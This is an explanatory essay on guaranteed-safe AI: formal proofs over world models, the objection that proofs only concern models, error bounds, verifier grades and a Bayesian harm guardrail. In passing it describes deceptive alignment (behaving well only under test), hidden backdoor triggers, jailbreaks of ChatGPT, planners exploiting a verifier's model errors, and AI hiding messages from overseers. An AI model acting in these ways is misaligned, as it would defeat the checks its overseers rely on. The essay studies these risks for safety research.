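# Guaranteed-safe AI and the objection that proofs only concern models

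## What guaranteed-safe AI promises, and the objection to it

Guaranteed-safe AI (GS AI) is a family of proposals for giving an AI system a safety guarantee, in the form of a number or a proof, that outsiders can check. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues named the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (May 2024), a position paper whose seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark, and several specialists in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines. The paper calls for AI systems in dangerous roles to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and for developers to be responsible for showing that their systems do. Critics reply that a proof applies only to a description of the world, which may not match the world itself.

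### What a proof needs

A formal proof is a finite list of statements in an exact symbolic language. Each statement either is a premise, which the prover assumes, or follows from earlier statements by rules fixed in advance. A computer can check every step, but it cannot use logic alone to check whether the premises are true.

The classic example comes from geometry. The proof that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees is beyond dispute, yet a triangle drawn on a globe from the North Pole to the equator and back can have three right angles. The theorem still holds, because its premises describe a flat plane and the globe's surface is curved. The computer scientist Paulson (2025) points out in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that the Greeks knew the Earth was round when they built their geometry on infinite flat planes.

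Now take a robot arm in a workshop, with a marked zone on the floor where people stand. An AI system decides where the tip of the arm should go next. Suppose that it only ever commands points at least 5 cm outside the zone, and that the tip never strays more than 2 cm from the commanded point. Then

distance(tip, zone) ≥ distance(command, zone) − distance(tip, command) ≥ 5 − 2 = 3 cm,

so the tip never enters the zone. This is a complete proof, if a small one. Its two premises are of very different kinds. The 5 cm is a fact about software, and a simple filter that blocks any other command can make it true. The 2 cm is a claim about motors, joints and loads, and someone has to go and measure it.

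### The three components

In GS AI, the claim about the motors is part of the *world model*, a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. In this example, the distance between the tip and the zone must stay above zero. The *verifier* is the procedure that proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does; in this example, the proof is one line of subtraction.

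Guaranteed-safe AI needs a world model because people care about outcomes, such as where the steel ends up. Without one, Dalrymple and colleagues explain, a verifier can only establish relations between inputs and outputs, such as which commands follow which camera images.

The 2024 definition allows guarantees of several strengths. The strongest is a proof covering every input, followed by an upper bound on the probability of a violation, and then an estimate of such a bound that converges as the computation runs longer. The definition requires the world model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution by allowing more behaviour than the real system can show. For example, the 2 cm allowance permits wobbles in every direction, including some that the real arm never makes, and these extra wobbles do not invalidate the proof.

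One attraction of the scheme is that nobody needs to understand the neural network that proposes the commands, as long as the verifier approves each one before it reaches the motors. But the specification needs care. The version above covers only the tip of the arm, so the elbow could swing through the zone without violating the specification.

### Why the proponents distrust testing

Developers mostly check today's AI models by testing and by red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this finds real faults, but they argue that failing to find faults doesn't support a firm number for how safe a model is. OpenAI and its testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its precautions within a day of release. A saboteur could even give a model a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect.

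Under favourable conditions, testing can estimate a system's failure rate. Proponents suggest that if an autonomous car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, though the bound for 95% confidence is nearer three. The estimate holds only while driving conditions stay the same. Human drivers may grow more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them, which would make the earlier miles weaker evidence. A sufficiently capable AI system might also recognise a test and behave well only for its duration, which researchers call deceptive alignment. More test runs of the same kind would not expose this. Proponents conclude that high-stakes systems need a guarantee derived from an explicit model, with testing in a supporting role.

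### The stronger claim of 2023

Two of the seventeen authors had already gone further. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that provable safety is the *only* path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across all tasks. They propose software that carries a machine-checkable proof of its own compliance, and hardware that refuses to run anything else. They extend the idea to graphics chips, drones and DNA synthesisers. Finding such proofs may take a very strong AI, but checking them is easy (they point to a proof checker of 300 lines of Python), so nobody has to trust the AI that found them. They argue that anyone who wants an AGI that "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons" should run only versions that provably obey those requirements. In a talk that December, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023)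 said that by "provable" he meant that the laws of physics make the harm impossible.

Tegmark and Omohundro defend the word "only" by appealing to Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement that is true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They reason that because computers have finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a hostile AGI may well find.

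This seems right for a computer considered as an abstract machine. A full description of a finite machine leaves nothing open, so a safety property either has a proof or fails in some run that the machine can perform. The argument is much less convincing for the physical world. Axioms about an arm and a workshop leave a great deal open, so a missing proof may only mean that the axioms are too weak. The converse, that a proof rules out harm, matters more for safety. Even with a proof, an intruder can do harm through anything the axioms got wrong, and Gödel's theorem does not rule that out.

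Tegmark and Omohundro were aware of the gap. One of the challenge problems at the end of their paper is to treat a physical device as an approximate computation, bound the error of the approximation, and turn that into practical bounds on behaviour. The worry had also appeared in print before their paper. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that "provably safe" AGI was feasible, partly because any such proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories.

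The 2024 paper is more moderate about what counts as a guarantee, since it accepts a bound on a probability. It is hardly more moderate about the need for one, since it too argues that its approach is necessary and that the main alternatives are inadequate.

### The objection

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024), a long post on the forum LessWrong, gives the fullest statement of the case against guaranteed-safe AI. Dickson's first challenge is that mathematical proofs work on symbol systems and not on the world. A prover needs a fully specified set of rules. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set, and even if they did, someone would still have to supply accurate data about the starting conditions. A proof that a drone is safe is therefore a proof about a model of the drone, and that model is, in his words, "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain".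 Dickson concludes that nobody will obtain strong proofs about how AI systems behave in the physical world. At best, there will be guarantees about rough approximations of that behaviour over short periods.

The short periods matter because errors accumulate. If wear in the robot arm's joints adds a millimetre a day to the 2 cm allowance, the 3 cm margin will be gone in a month, though the proof will not have changed.

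Dickson's best illustration is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to guarantee that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. They had no proof about the descent itself, and a short circuit or one defective transistor could still have made the verified program fail.

Dickson's argument is strongest when he applies the proponents' reasoning about adversaries to their own proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues reject testing partly because an attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. If so, Dickson observes, they need strong guarantees about the physical world itself, not rough approximations. This argument can be extended, because an attacker who can search for untested inputs can also search for places where the world departs from the model, which the proof doesn't cover.

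Dickson is less fair in treating the two papers as a single programme that seeks failure rates of zero. That describes the 2023 paper reasonably well but the 2024 paper rather badly. The difference matters less for catastrophic harms, where a tolerable bound would have to be very close to zero anyway. Both sides accept the central premise. Nora Ammann, one of the seventeen people who wrote the 2024 paper, grants in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the guarantees are about a model and that no model represents the world perfectly. She denies that this makes them useless, because a model can include its own uncertainty and the guarantee can then account for it.

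### An old quarrel about programs

Computer scientists had this argument forty years ago. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, discussed a false alarm from 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, mistook the rising moon for a large contingent of Soviet missiles on its way to the United States. He argued that a proof that the program was correct would not have helped. His diagram placed the designers' model of the world between the program and the world itself. A "proof of correctness" shows that a program agrees with a specification, and programmers write both in the terms of the model, so Smith wanted to call it a proof of "relative consistency" instead. He wrote that there was no theory at all of the link between the model and the world. Nobody at Thule had put the moon in the model, so the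 proof would have succeeded and the alarm would still have sounded. Simulations would not have helped much either, since engineers build them from the same models.

The philosopher James Fetzer drew a harsher conclusion three years later, in *Program verification*. He argued that deductive proof suits algorithms, which are logical structures, but that a program running on a machine is a causal thing, and a completely reliable guarantee of its performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". The reaction was furious. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, accused him of attacking a goal the field had never had, the absolute guarantee. Fetzer later insisted that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics, so the two sides disagreed less than the tone of the exchange would suggest.

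Paulson, looking back, thinks that Fetzer's argument succeeds only against someone who would give up testing altogether. His example is seL4, the verified core of an operating system. Its engineers still test the code that they assume is correct in their proofs, the configurations that the proofs don't cover, the timing, and whether the interface is what they meant to build. He adds that, on the evidence so far, bugs do not turn up in the verified code itself. This supports the proponents, because it shows that proofs about a model can carry over to working machines. But it is also the most favourable case, because manufacturers design computer chips to behave like their model and throw away the ones that don't, whereas no one built the weather or a crowd to match a model. Nancy Leveson, whose systems approach to safety Tegmark and Omohundro praise, holds a view much closer to Smith's. In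 a column that the blogger egdaylight excerpts, she writes that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", and that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements.

### Three questions in one

The objection that "the model is not the world" applies to every model, good or bad, so we can't use it by itself to judge whether a particular guarantee deserves trust. It conflates three questions that can have different answers for the same system.

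The model of the robot arm is accurate if the tip stays within 2 cm of the commanded point. If the arm picks up a heavy casting and sags by 6 cm, the premise is false and the proof guarantees nothing about that movement. A simplified model can still be accurate. "Within 2 cm" leaves out nearly everything about the arm, but it may still be true throughout the arm's working life. "Severely simplified" is therefore the least damaging of Dickson's three adjectives.

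*Can anyone know how accurate it is?* The 2 cm limit might always hold without anyone being justified in relying on it. If engineers record 10,000 movements and none strays further than 2 cm, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 future movements will, provided that those movements come from the same conditions as the recorded ones. The proponents objected to testing because it relies on this assumption, but their world model relies on it too. The problem extends to the laws of physics. Paulson quotes the physicist Eugene Wigner: "Every empirical law has the disquieting quality that one does not know its limitations." An adversary makes the problem worse because he chooses the conditions.

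*Is the resulting bound tight enough to use?* The engineers could stop worrying about sagging and wear by raising the allowance from 2 cm to 30 cm. The model would then almost certainly be true, and they would have good reason to think so. But the arm would have to stay more than 30 cm from the zone, and it might no longer reach the parts it needs to pick up. If it kept working 5 cm from the zone, subtracting the allowance would give a guaranteed clearance of minus 25 cm, which rules out nothing. Similarly, a probabilistic proof might show only that the chance of harm is at most 1. Logicians call such guarantees vacuous, meaning that they are true but useless.

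Making a model more cautious makes it more accurate, and makes its accuracy easier to establish, but it also loosens the bound. For a robot arm, this may mean losing a few centimetres of reach. People disagree sharply about whether the bounds would still be useful for larger systems. One participant in the discussion under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that cautious models can yield anything better than vacuous bounds.

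## The general reply: count the model's error in the guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues address the worry that the world is too complex or chaotic to model accurately enough. Like Ammann, they first answer that the model should include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. They also argue more generally that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would itself be evidence that accurate models are possible, and that every other approach to AI safety also rests on assumptions that could be false.

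They want the model to handle two kinds of uncertainty. *Bayesian* uncertainty is the kind people can express as a probability, such as the chance that a well-tested motor fails this week. *Knightian* uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is the kind for which nobody can justify a single probability, such as the chance that a customer puts the motor to a use its makers never thought of. The abstract of the paper's third version, from July 2024, mentions both kinds, while the second version's abstract mentions neither.

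### A bound that includes the error

Dalrymple and colleagues give what they call a very simple example in a footnote. Suppose the safety specification covers n steps, and we have reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a policy (a rule that chooses the AI system's actions from its observations) provably meets the specification in the model, then we should believe that it will meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

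The footnote has no derivation, but a short one exists. Call the model right at a step if what happens is among the things it allowed. If the model is right at every step, the proof covers the real course of events, and nothing violates the specification. So the chance of safety is at least the chance that the model is right n times running:

P(right at all n steps) = P(right at step 1) × P(right at step 2, given right at step 1) × … × P(right at step n, given right at all earlier steps) ≥ (1 − ε)^n.

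The last part holds only if every factor is at least 1 − ε. So ε has to be an upper bound on the chance of an error at each step, whatever happened in the error-free steps before it, rather than an average over many runs.

Suppose, for example, that a defect in a robot arm's joint makes exactly one movement in every 10,000 go wrong, at regular intervals, and nobody knows where in the cycle the arm starts. Any given movement has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being bad, but every run of 10,000 contains a bad one, and after 9,999 good movements the next is certain to go wrong. The formula gives a 37% chance that a run of 10,000 movements is error-free, when the true chance is zero.

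If ε is only an average, all that follows is the union bound: the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. The chance of safety is then at least 1 − nε, and the faulty joint shows that no better bound holds in general. For ε = 0.0001 the two formulas give these minimum chances of safety:

| Steps | (1 − ε)^n | 1 − nε |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
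| 1,000 | 0.905 | 0.900 |
| 10,000 | 0.368 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 0.00005 | 0 (the formula is negative) |

An arm that moves once a second makes 10,000 movements in under three hours. To keep a 99% chance of safety for a year, ε would have to be about 3 in 10 billion.

Both bounds are pessimistic, because they count every model error as a violation. If an arm strays 2.5 cm when the model allowed 2 cm, the model is wrong, but the arm is still well away from a zone 5 cm away. Errors that cluster also lower the probability of safety by less than the formulas suggest. Suppose the only danger is that someone has fitted a heavier gripper, which would spoil the whole run from the first movement. If the chance of that is 1 in 10,000, the chance of safety is 0.9999 however long the run is.

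Often the verifier can't rule out violations even inside the model, and can only show that their probability is at most δ. A real violation then needs either a model error or a violation that the model already allowed for, so

P(violation) ≤ δ + 1 − (1 − ε)^n.

With δ = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the chance of safety is at least 0.905 − 0.01 = 0.895. Multiplying 0.905 by 0.99 would give a slightly higher bound, but that is valid only if model errors don't fall mainly on runs that would otherwise have been safe. If ε is only an average, the bound is 1 − nε − δ, or 0.89.

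When a model predicts probabilities, one outcome can't show that it was wrong. For example, rain doesn't refute a forecast of a 30% chance of rain. For such models, ε has to be the largest difference between the predicted and the true probability of any event at the next step. The same bounds then hold, but ε is much harder to measure.

### Where the error rate comes from

The footnote assumes that someone has a reason to trust ε. The obvious way to get one is to compare the model with reality many times. By the arithmetic used earlier for 10,000 movements, it takes about 30,000 independent comparisons without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000.

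The amount of testing that approach requires grows quickly. To support a 99% chance of safety over n steps, the error rate has to be about 0.01/n, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300n error-free steps. A guarantee for one year would need 300 years of tests. Testing the finished system directly would take just as long, since engineers would have to run it for a year 300 times without a failure. So a world model saves no testing if engineers treat it as a black box and estimate its error from data alone.

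Engineers can still save work by reusing one tested model for many policies, and they can test it without ever running a dangerous policy. They can also draw on established science. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that current physics is completely accurate within known limits, and that what lies outside them, such as quantum gravity, seems irrelevant to today's AI systems. The specification can then require the system to stay within those limits. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even perfect physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws, so the evidence for them must again come from observation.

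Statisticians can also bound a model's error without understanding what causes it. In the simplest version of conformal prediction, engineers record how far the arm strays on 9,999 movements and take the largest deviation as the allowance. If the next movement is of the same kind as the others, so that shuffling their order would make no difference, the chance that it exceeds the allowance is at most 1 in 10,000, because each of the 10,000 movements is equally likely to have the largest deviation. The chance that at least one of the next 1,000 movements exceeds the allowance is at most 1,000/10,999, or about 9%. These bounds depend on the assumption about shuffling, which fails if the joints wear or if a new policy sends the arm to places where the old one never went.

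The new policy is the harder problem, because the AI system searches for plans that pass the verifier instead of picking them at random, and some may pass only because the model is wrong about them. Suppose a million plans pass, and each would have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of causing harm if picked blindly. A planner that exploited the model's faults could choose the worst of the million, and the union bound would then allow up to a 1 in 10 chance of harm. An adversary who looks for such faults has the same advantage.

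*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) describes a technique that would help here, although she proposes it for another purpose. To stop an AI system from hiding messages or side effects in its answers, she would have the verifier prove that a solution is the only correct one. The AI system could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys one bit of information. It also couldn't choose the plan that best exploits the model's errors, because it would have only one plan to offer. Where proving uniqueness is too hard, she would instead limit how much information the AI system's choice can carry.

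### Sets of probabilities

The footnote adds the error on after the proof. Appendix B of the same paper gives a formal definition in which the uncertainty is part of the model from the start. The world model m takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what the system observes next and what state the world enters. The verifier V takes a policy and a world model, and returns a set of numbers between 0 and 1:

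m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

V : Π × M → P([0, 1])

Here S, A and O are the possible states, actions and observations, and Π and M are the possible policies and world models. Δ means "probability distributions over" and P means "sets of". The safety specification scores each policy in each world model between 0 and 1, and the verifier's numbers are its values for that specification. A system qualifies if these values fall in a range that someone has declared permissible.

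When the model returns several distributions and treats them all as possible, they form a *credal set*. Suppose that the robot arm enters the forbidden zone on 1 movement in 100,000 with a light load and 1 in 1,000 with a heavy load, and that the factory's limit is 1 in 10,000. An engineer who is 99% sure that the load is light can average the two rates, which gives about 1 in 50,000, and the arm passes. If nobody can justify the 99%, the model should return both distributions. The verifier reports a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, and the upper end is over the limit, so the arm stays switched off. A guarantee can reflect Knightian uncertainty in this way because it has to hold for the worst distribution in the set.

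To fit the footnote's ε into this scheme, let the set contain every mixture that gives weight 1 − ε to the model's own prediction and weight ε to any prediction. For a policy that never violates the specification in the original model, the worst-case chance of staying safe over n steps is then exactly (1 − ε)^n. The condition about earlier steps holds automatically, because the set applies in every state the system can reach. Engineers can also vary ε by location, making it small in the well-measured middle of the workshop and large near its edges. This would favour plans that keep to the middle.

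A wider set is more likely to contain the truth, but at the extreme the verifier returns the whole range from 0 to 1, a vacuous guarantee. Appendix B doesn't require the set to contain the truth. The informal definition requires the model to cover every relevant effect, but the formal version has no such condition, so a policy can satisfy it with a false world model. Dickson could fairly say that the formal definition doesn't answer his objection.

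The appendix also seems to contain a slip. It allows a verifier to run forever and produce increasingly accurate estimates, so its set of values should shrink over time. But the printed condition makes each earlier set part of the later ones, so the sets can only grow.

### Grades of world model and verifier

Since few systems will ever have a perfect model and a complete proof, Dalrymple and colleagues grade both. Their scale for world models runs from 0 to 5:

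- **Level 0** has no world model. Assumptions about the world are hidden in the training data and in the way developers built the system.
- **Level 1** uses a trained simulator as a black box. The verifier now has something to query, but nobody can inspect the reasons for its predictions.
- **Level 2** uses a learned system that generates many candidate models of cause and effect. People can test it by checking whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists already accept.
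- **Level 3** uses models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited, even if a machine helped to write them.
- **Level 4** adds a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of the fundamental laws of physics.
- **Level 5** needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

An abstraction is sound if summarising the starting state and then running the simplified model for a step allows every result that could come from running the detailed physics for a step and then summarising. The 2 cm allowance for the robot arm would be sound in this sense if someone derived it from the mechanics of the joints, and not only from measurements.

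The paper sets no minimum level for world models. It counts a 2024 proposal by Bengio, whose approach it places on level 2, as a central example of guaranteed-safe AI, so the family extends at least that far down. It places models that engineers write by hand on level 4 or 5. This is generous, because one of its examples is epidemic simulators, which nobody has derived from the laws of physics.

The guarantee for a single system can depend on both a rigorous model of its machinery and a weaker model of its interactions with society. If the first has a 1 in a million chance of being wrong and the second a 1 in 10 chance, the chance that either model is wrong is at least 1 in 10.

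The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10:

| Level | What the verifier does | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee | Nothing |
| 1 | Runs ad hoc tests | Some evidence about faults |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests | Results that outsiders can audit and compare |
| 3 | Fills in test templates at random | Wider coverage |
| 4 | Adapts its inputs to the system's responses (black-box fuzzing) | An active search for failures |
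| 5 | Also watches the system's internal states (white-box fuzzing) | Access to parts that ordinary inputs seldom reach |
| 6 | Uses a method that would cover every input if it ran forever | A guarantee in the limit |
| 7 | Does the same, but looks first where trouble is likeliest | Earlier discovery of likely failures |
| 8 | Calculates how much it has left uncovered when it stops | A usable figure after a finite time |
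| 9 | Proves an upper limit on the probability of failure in the model | A number that the probability in the model cannot exceed |
| 10 | Gives a proof short enough for people to read | Checking by human beings |

Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need level 8, 9 or 10, but their definition of guaranteed-safe AI also admits guarantees that hold only in the limit, which belong on levels 6 and 7. Ammann acknowledges that nobody can trust the estimate behind such a guarantee at any given moment, since the computation may have missed a whole class of failures. She adds that the estimate at least becomes steadily more trustworthy with more computation. Convergence in the limit doesn't ensure this, because an estimate can get worse for a long time before it gets better.

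A better verifier doesn't make up for a poor world model. A level 10 proof about a level 1 simulator is flawless, but nobody understands the simulator it is about. Dickson's objection is aimed at the scale for world models, where the strongest claims, those of level 4, have the fewest working examples.

### Does a dangerous AI show that good models are possible?

Some critics doubt that accurate models of complex systems are possible even in principle. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that in many of the most worrying scenarios, an AI system makes complicated plans and carries them out very reliably. If AI systems can do that, they reason, it must be possible to create sufficiently accurate world models.

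This argument works against someone who thinks the world is thoroughly unpredictable, since they can't also fear an AI system that steers events with precision. But it doesn't show that people could have a model they can check, because competent action often relies on feedback. A cyclist stays upright by correcting each wobble as it comes, though she couldn't write down the equations for a bicycle or predict her exact path over the next ten seconds. An AI system that tries something, watches the result and tries again may be just as competent and contain nothing an auditor could use.

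One of Ammann's own examples also shows that a model can work well without the certified error bound that a guarantee needs. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in a simulation that its engineers had fitted to data. The contact between the soft rubber and the ball was the hardest part to model, but an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. The robot supports Ammann's point that a model can leave out fine detail, but she also notes that the approximation has no certified error bound.

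A dangerous plan also needs less knowledge than a guarantee, because the planner needs only one route to work and may get several attempts, while the verifier has to account for every route. For example, an arsonist only has to know that dry timber burns, but someone who guarantees that a warehouse will not burn down has to consider every way a fire could start.

Dalrymple and colleagues partly concede the point for human behaviour. They doubt that anyone could build a model of people that is both highly accurate and easy to interpret, since such a model would itself amount to an AGI. They would rather list the things people might do and require safety for each. They also observe that the rules of chess are far simpler than a program that plays chess well, so a readable model of a domain may be easier to get than a readable policy. Chess is a favourable example because people wrote its rules.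 Dalrymple and colleagues leave open whether the model or the policy is easier to get in a given domain, which they consider an empirical question.

The defenders can use feedback too. Dickson expects guarantees to cover only short periods, and Ammann replies that short guarantees would still be useful. She describes pairing an advanced controller with a simpler, more cautious one. The advanced controller runs only while the verifier can show, a couple of steps ahead, that the cautious one could still return the system to safety. If that is about to change, the cautious controller takes over.

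This makes the proofs much easier, and it stops errors in the system's position from building up, because each check starts from a fresh measurement. The risk of a model error still builds up, however. With ε = 0.0001, the model is right throughout a two-step window with probability 0.9998, but the probability that it is right throughout 5,000 such windows is 0.368, the same as before. To do better, the designers need a runtime monitor to detect a model error and recover from it before it does harm.

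### Every strategy rests on assumptions

The paper's last reply is that the objection is "fully general", because any strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the real world, and a world model only makes these beliefs explicit. Dalrymple and colleagues add that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that an AI system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any other means.

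The first half of this is right and matters in practice. A team that tests a chatbot and declares it safe is assuming that the public will behave much as the testers did, and may never write that assumption down. In other safety-critical industries, developers have to state the assumptions behind their safety calculations, and the regulator can reject them. Guaranteed-safe AI would extend that practice to AI systems.

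But even if all strategies rest on assumptions, some assumptions are better than others. Someone who switches a machine off and padlocks the switch assumes that the padlock will hold, which is a much smaller assumption than that a model of the economy is accurate. Ammann claims, more cautiously, that unless someone solves the problem of giving advanced AI the right goals, it is "not immediately clear" that guaranteed-safe AI needs more assumptions than other approaches, or more contentious ones. That is hard to deny, but it is no reason to think that guaranteed-safe AI needs fewer assumptions.

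Writing a model down also doesn't reveal what is missing from it. The warning system's model at Thule left out the moon, so a reviewer would have found no assumption about the moon to question. A learned simulator is even harder to review, because its assumptions are written down only as numbers in a file. The reply has force from level 3 upwards, where experts have read the model, but very little at level 1.

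The further step, that ensuring an outcome requires an accurate model, holds only if "ensure" means proving in advance that the outcome will happen. People can bring about an outcome without such a model. Sailors prevented scurvy with citrus fruit long before anyone had heard of vitamin C, because they relied on experience. The proponents consider that kind of evidence too weak for advanced AI. They may be right, but they need a separate argument for it.

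### Is it still a guarantee?

A guarantee that includes the model's error is a number such as 0.905, and people disagree about what to call it. Dickson wrote in August 2024 that the proponents' claims would be much more reasonable if they wanted only rough estimates of failure rates, but he thought most of them wanted proof that the rate is zero. Engineers already estimate the chance that a bridge will fail or a drone will crash, and they don't call the results guarantees.

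Agustín Martínez Suñé, in a comment under Dickson's post, called this description inaccurate and unfair to the 2024 paper. The safety specification can be about probabilities, so the framework never required a failure rate of zero, only a bound on the rate. The verifier doesn't have to produce a formal proof either. A procedure that computes the bound would also count if its speed of convergence is known. He added that the ambitious version is worth defining even if it proves impossible, because people can measure present methods against it.

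Dickson replied that the threats people care about most need near-certainty anyway. He said nobody would be interested in a guarantee that left a 1% chance of a DNA synthesiser producing a dangerous pathogen, and he asked for an example of a useful guarantee that was not close to 100%. He also suspected that a guarantee with 50% confidence would take almost as much detailed modelling as one with nearly 100%. He went too far in counting the lowest grade of verifier, which gives no quantitative guarantee, as guaranteed-safe AI. The scale includes ordinary testing for comparison, and the paper says that some of the approaches on the scale don't qualify.

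Martínez Suñé is right about what the framework says. Even Tegmark, whose claims were the strongest, said in his 2023 talk that AGI should be illegal without provable safety bounds, or "quantitative safety bounds at least", just as it is illegal to sell medicines without them. But his comparison supports Dickson, because the numbers for medicines are estimates from clinical trials on samples of patients.

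The disagreement becomes clearer if we separate the proof from its premises. The statement "if the model's error rate is at most ε, the chance of safety is at least (1 − ε)^n" is a theorem, and "guarantee" is a fair word for it. The statement that the chance of safety is at least 0.905 also needs the premise about ε, and someone has estimated that. Taken together,

P(harm) ≤ P(the premises are false) + the bound that holds if they are true.

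If there is a 5% chance that the engineers have misjudged ε, no proof can bring the total below 5%, however small the second term is. That may be acceptable for a robot arm, but the tolerable risk of a catastrophe might be one in a million, and people would then have to be surer of the world model than they are of almost anything outside physics. Ammann objects that critics present a false choice between complete certainty and mere estimates. She is right that a proven bound is more than a guess, but it is no more reliable than the estimate it starts from.

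### Ammann's case, and the reply that it cannot be done

Ammann claims only that guaranteed-safe AI deserves serious investment and that no critique so far has shown otherwise. She doesn't claim that it will succeed or that it would deal with every risk from AI. The critiques she mainly had in mind were Dickson's post and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds argues, among other things, that nobody can reason formally about the billions of numbers inside a large neural network. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that the proofs would be about the world model, not the network.

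Her central idea is the *sound over-approximation*, a model that, like the 2 cm allowance, permits everything the real system can do and perhaps more. She uses it to answer Dickson's demand for detailed data about starting conditions. An exact forecast would need such data, but a model that only sets limits, such as an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature, often doesn't.

She restricts the approach to fields that scientists understand well and that chaos doesn't dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She considers it a poor fit for chatbots because natural language is too open-ended. She also admits that the systems verified so far are simpler than the ones she has in mind and took a great deal of labour to verify. She hopes AI will help people write the models, with narrow systems assisting human experts who can still read the result. She accepts that reasonable people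 can disagree about how soon that will happen.

In the discussion under her post, Hatfield-Dodds called the hope of useful over-approximations risible. He had attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape, but did not take up an offer to co-author it. He complains that the advocates talk about closed, well-understood fields when they discuss feasibility, but say that the world needs guarantees for current or near-future AI when they discuss importance. This is a fair criticism of the 2024 paper, whose examples run from translating computer code to stabilising the climate. It is less fair to Ammann, who says which uses she would exclude, although her list leaves out much of what people now use AI for.

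Hatfield-Dodds also remarks that runtime monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That is true of an unconditional guarantee, but if the guarantee depends on premises, it makes sense to monitor whether they still hold. Another participant, who works on guaranteed-safe AI, called the name a misnomer, saying that the approach contributes some of the layers of protection, all of them imperfect.

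Hatfield-Dodds gave no argument that over-approximations must fail, but Ammann had no worked example of one succeeding on a system of the size she is concerned with. Hatfield-Dodds called the programme vaporware and said he would love to see a demonstration, even if it lost him his bet. Another participant objected that the paper was less than a year old and that they knew of no researcher who had promised a significant project for 2024.

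## Bengio's Bayesian guardrail: bounding harm across many possible models

Three months after the position paper appeared, Bengio, who had signed it, presented some theorems and a small experiment with Cohen and other colleagues in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). They start with a large collection of candidate world models, which they call theories, and give each one a probability, rather than searching for a single model that deserves trust. When an AI system proposes an action, a guardrail estimates how likely the action is to cause harm and blocks it if the estimate is too high. The paper was published in the proceedings of the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

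The collection of theories is the world model, a yes-or-no variable called "harm" is the safety specification, and the comparison with a threshold is the verifier. Developers don't have to write down what counts as harm, but they need a process that generates data about it. The paper leaves that process to future work.

The probabilities come from Bayes' rule. Each theory starts with a *prior* probability. The rule multiplies this by the probability of the observations under that theory, then rescales the results across all theories so that they add up to 1. The rescaled figure is the theory's *posterior* probability.

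Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the members vote on whether an action is dangerous, the one who is right may be outvoted. Using the most pessimistic member's estimate avoids this, because the true probability of harm can't exceed the highest estimate. But a large committee will nearly always include someone who expects disaster, so the guardrail should ignore members whose theories the data have almost refuted. The theorems establish when it can safely do so.

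### Independent observations

The simpler theorem covers observations drawn independently from one fixed distribution, like repeated throws of the same die. It assumes that the theories can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on (the list may be infinite), that no two predict the same distribution of observations, and that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. Then, with probability 1, the true theory's posterior approaches 1 as the data accumulate, and from some point on it stays higher than that of any other theory.

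The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm under that theory, and picks the theory with the largest product. Call this cautious theory c and the true theory t. Once t has the highest posterior,

posterior(t) × harm(c) ≥ posterior(c) × harm(c) ≥ posterior(t) × harm(t).

The second inequality holds because c has the largest product. Dividing by posterior(t) gives harm(c) ≥ harm(t), so the cautious theory never underestimates the danger.

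Nobody can tell when that point has come. The theorem does not specify how many observations are needed, and a rival theory that predicts almost the same data as the true one can remain more probable for a very long time. The theorem also assumes that no two theories predict the same data, so it does not cover the awkward case in which two theories agree about everything anyone observes and disagree only about harm.

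### Observations that the agent influences

An agent's actions change what it sees next, so its observations aren't independent, and each theory must instead assign probabilities to whole sequences of observations. The list of theories may now contain duplicates, but it must still be countable and include the true theory with a prior above zero. The space of observations must also meet a mild technical condition, which any countable set satisfies.

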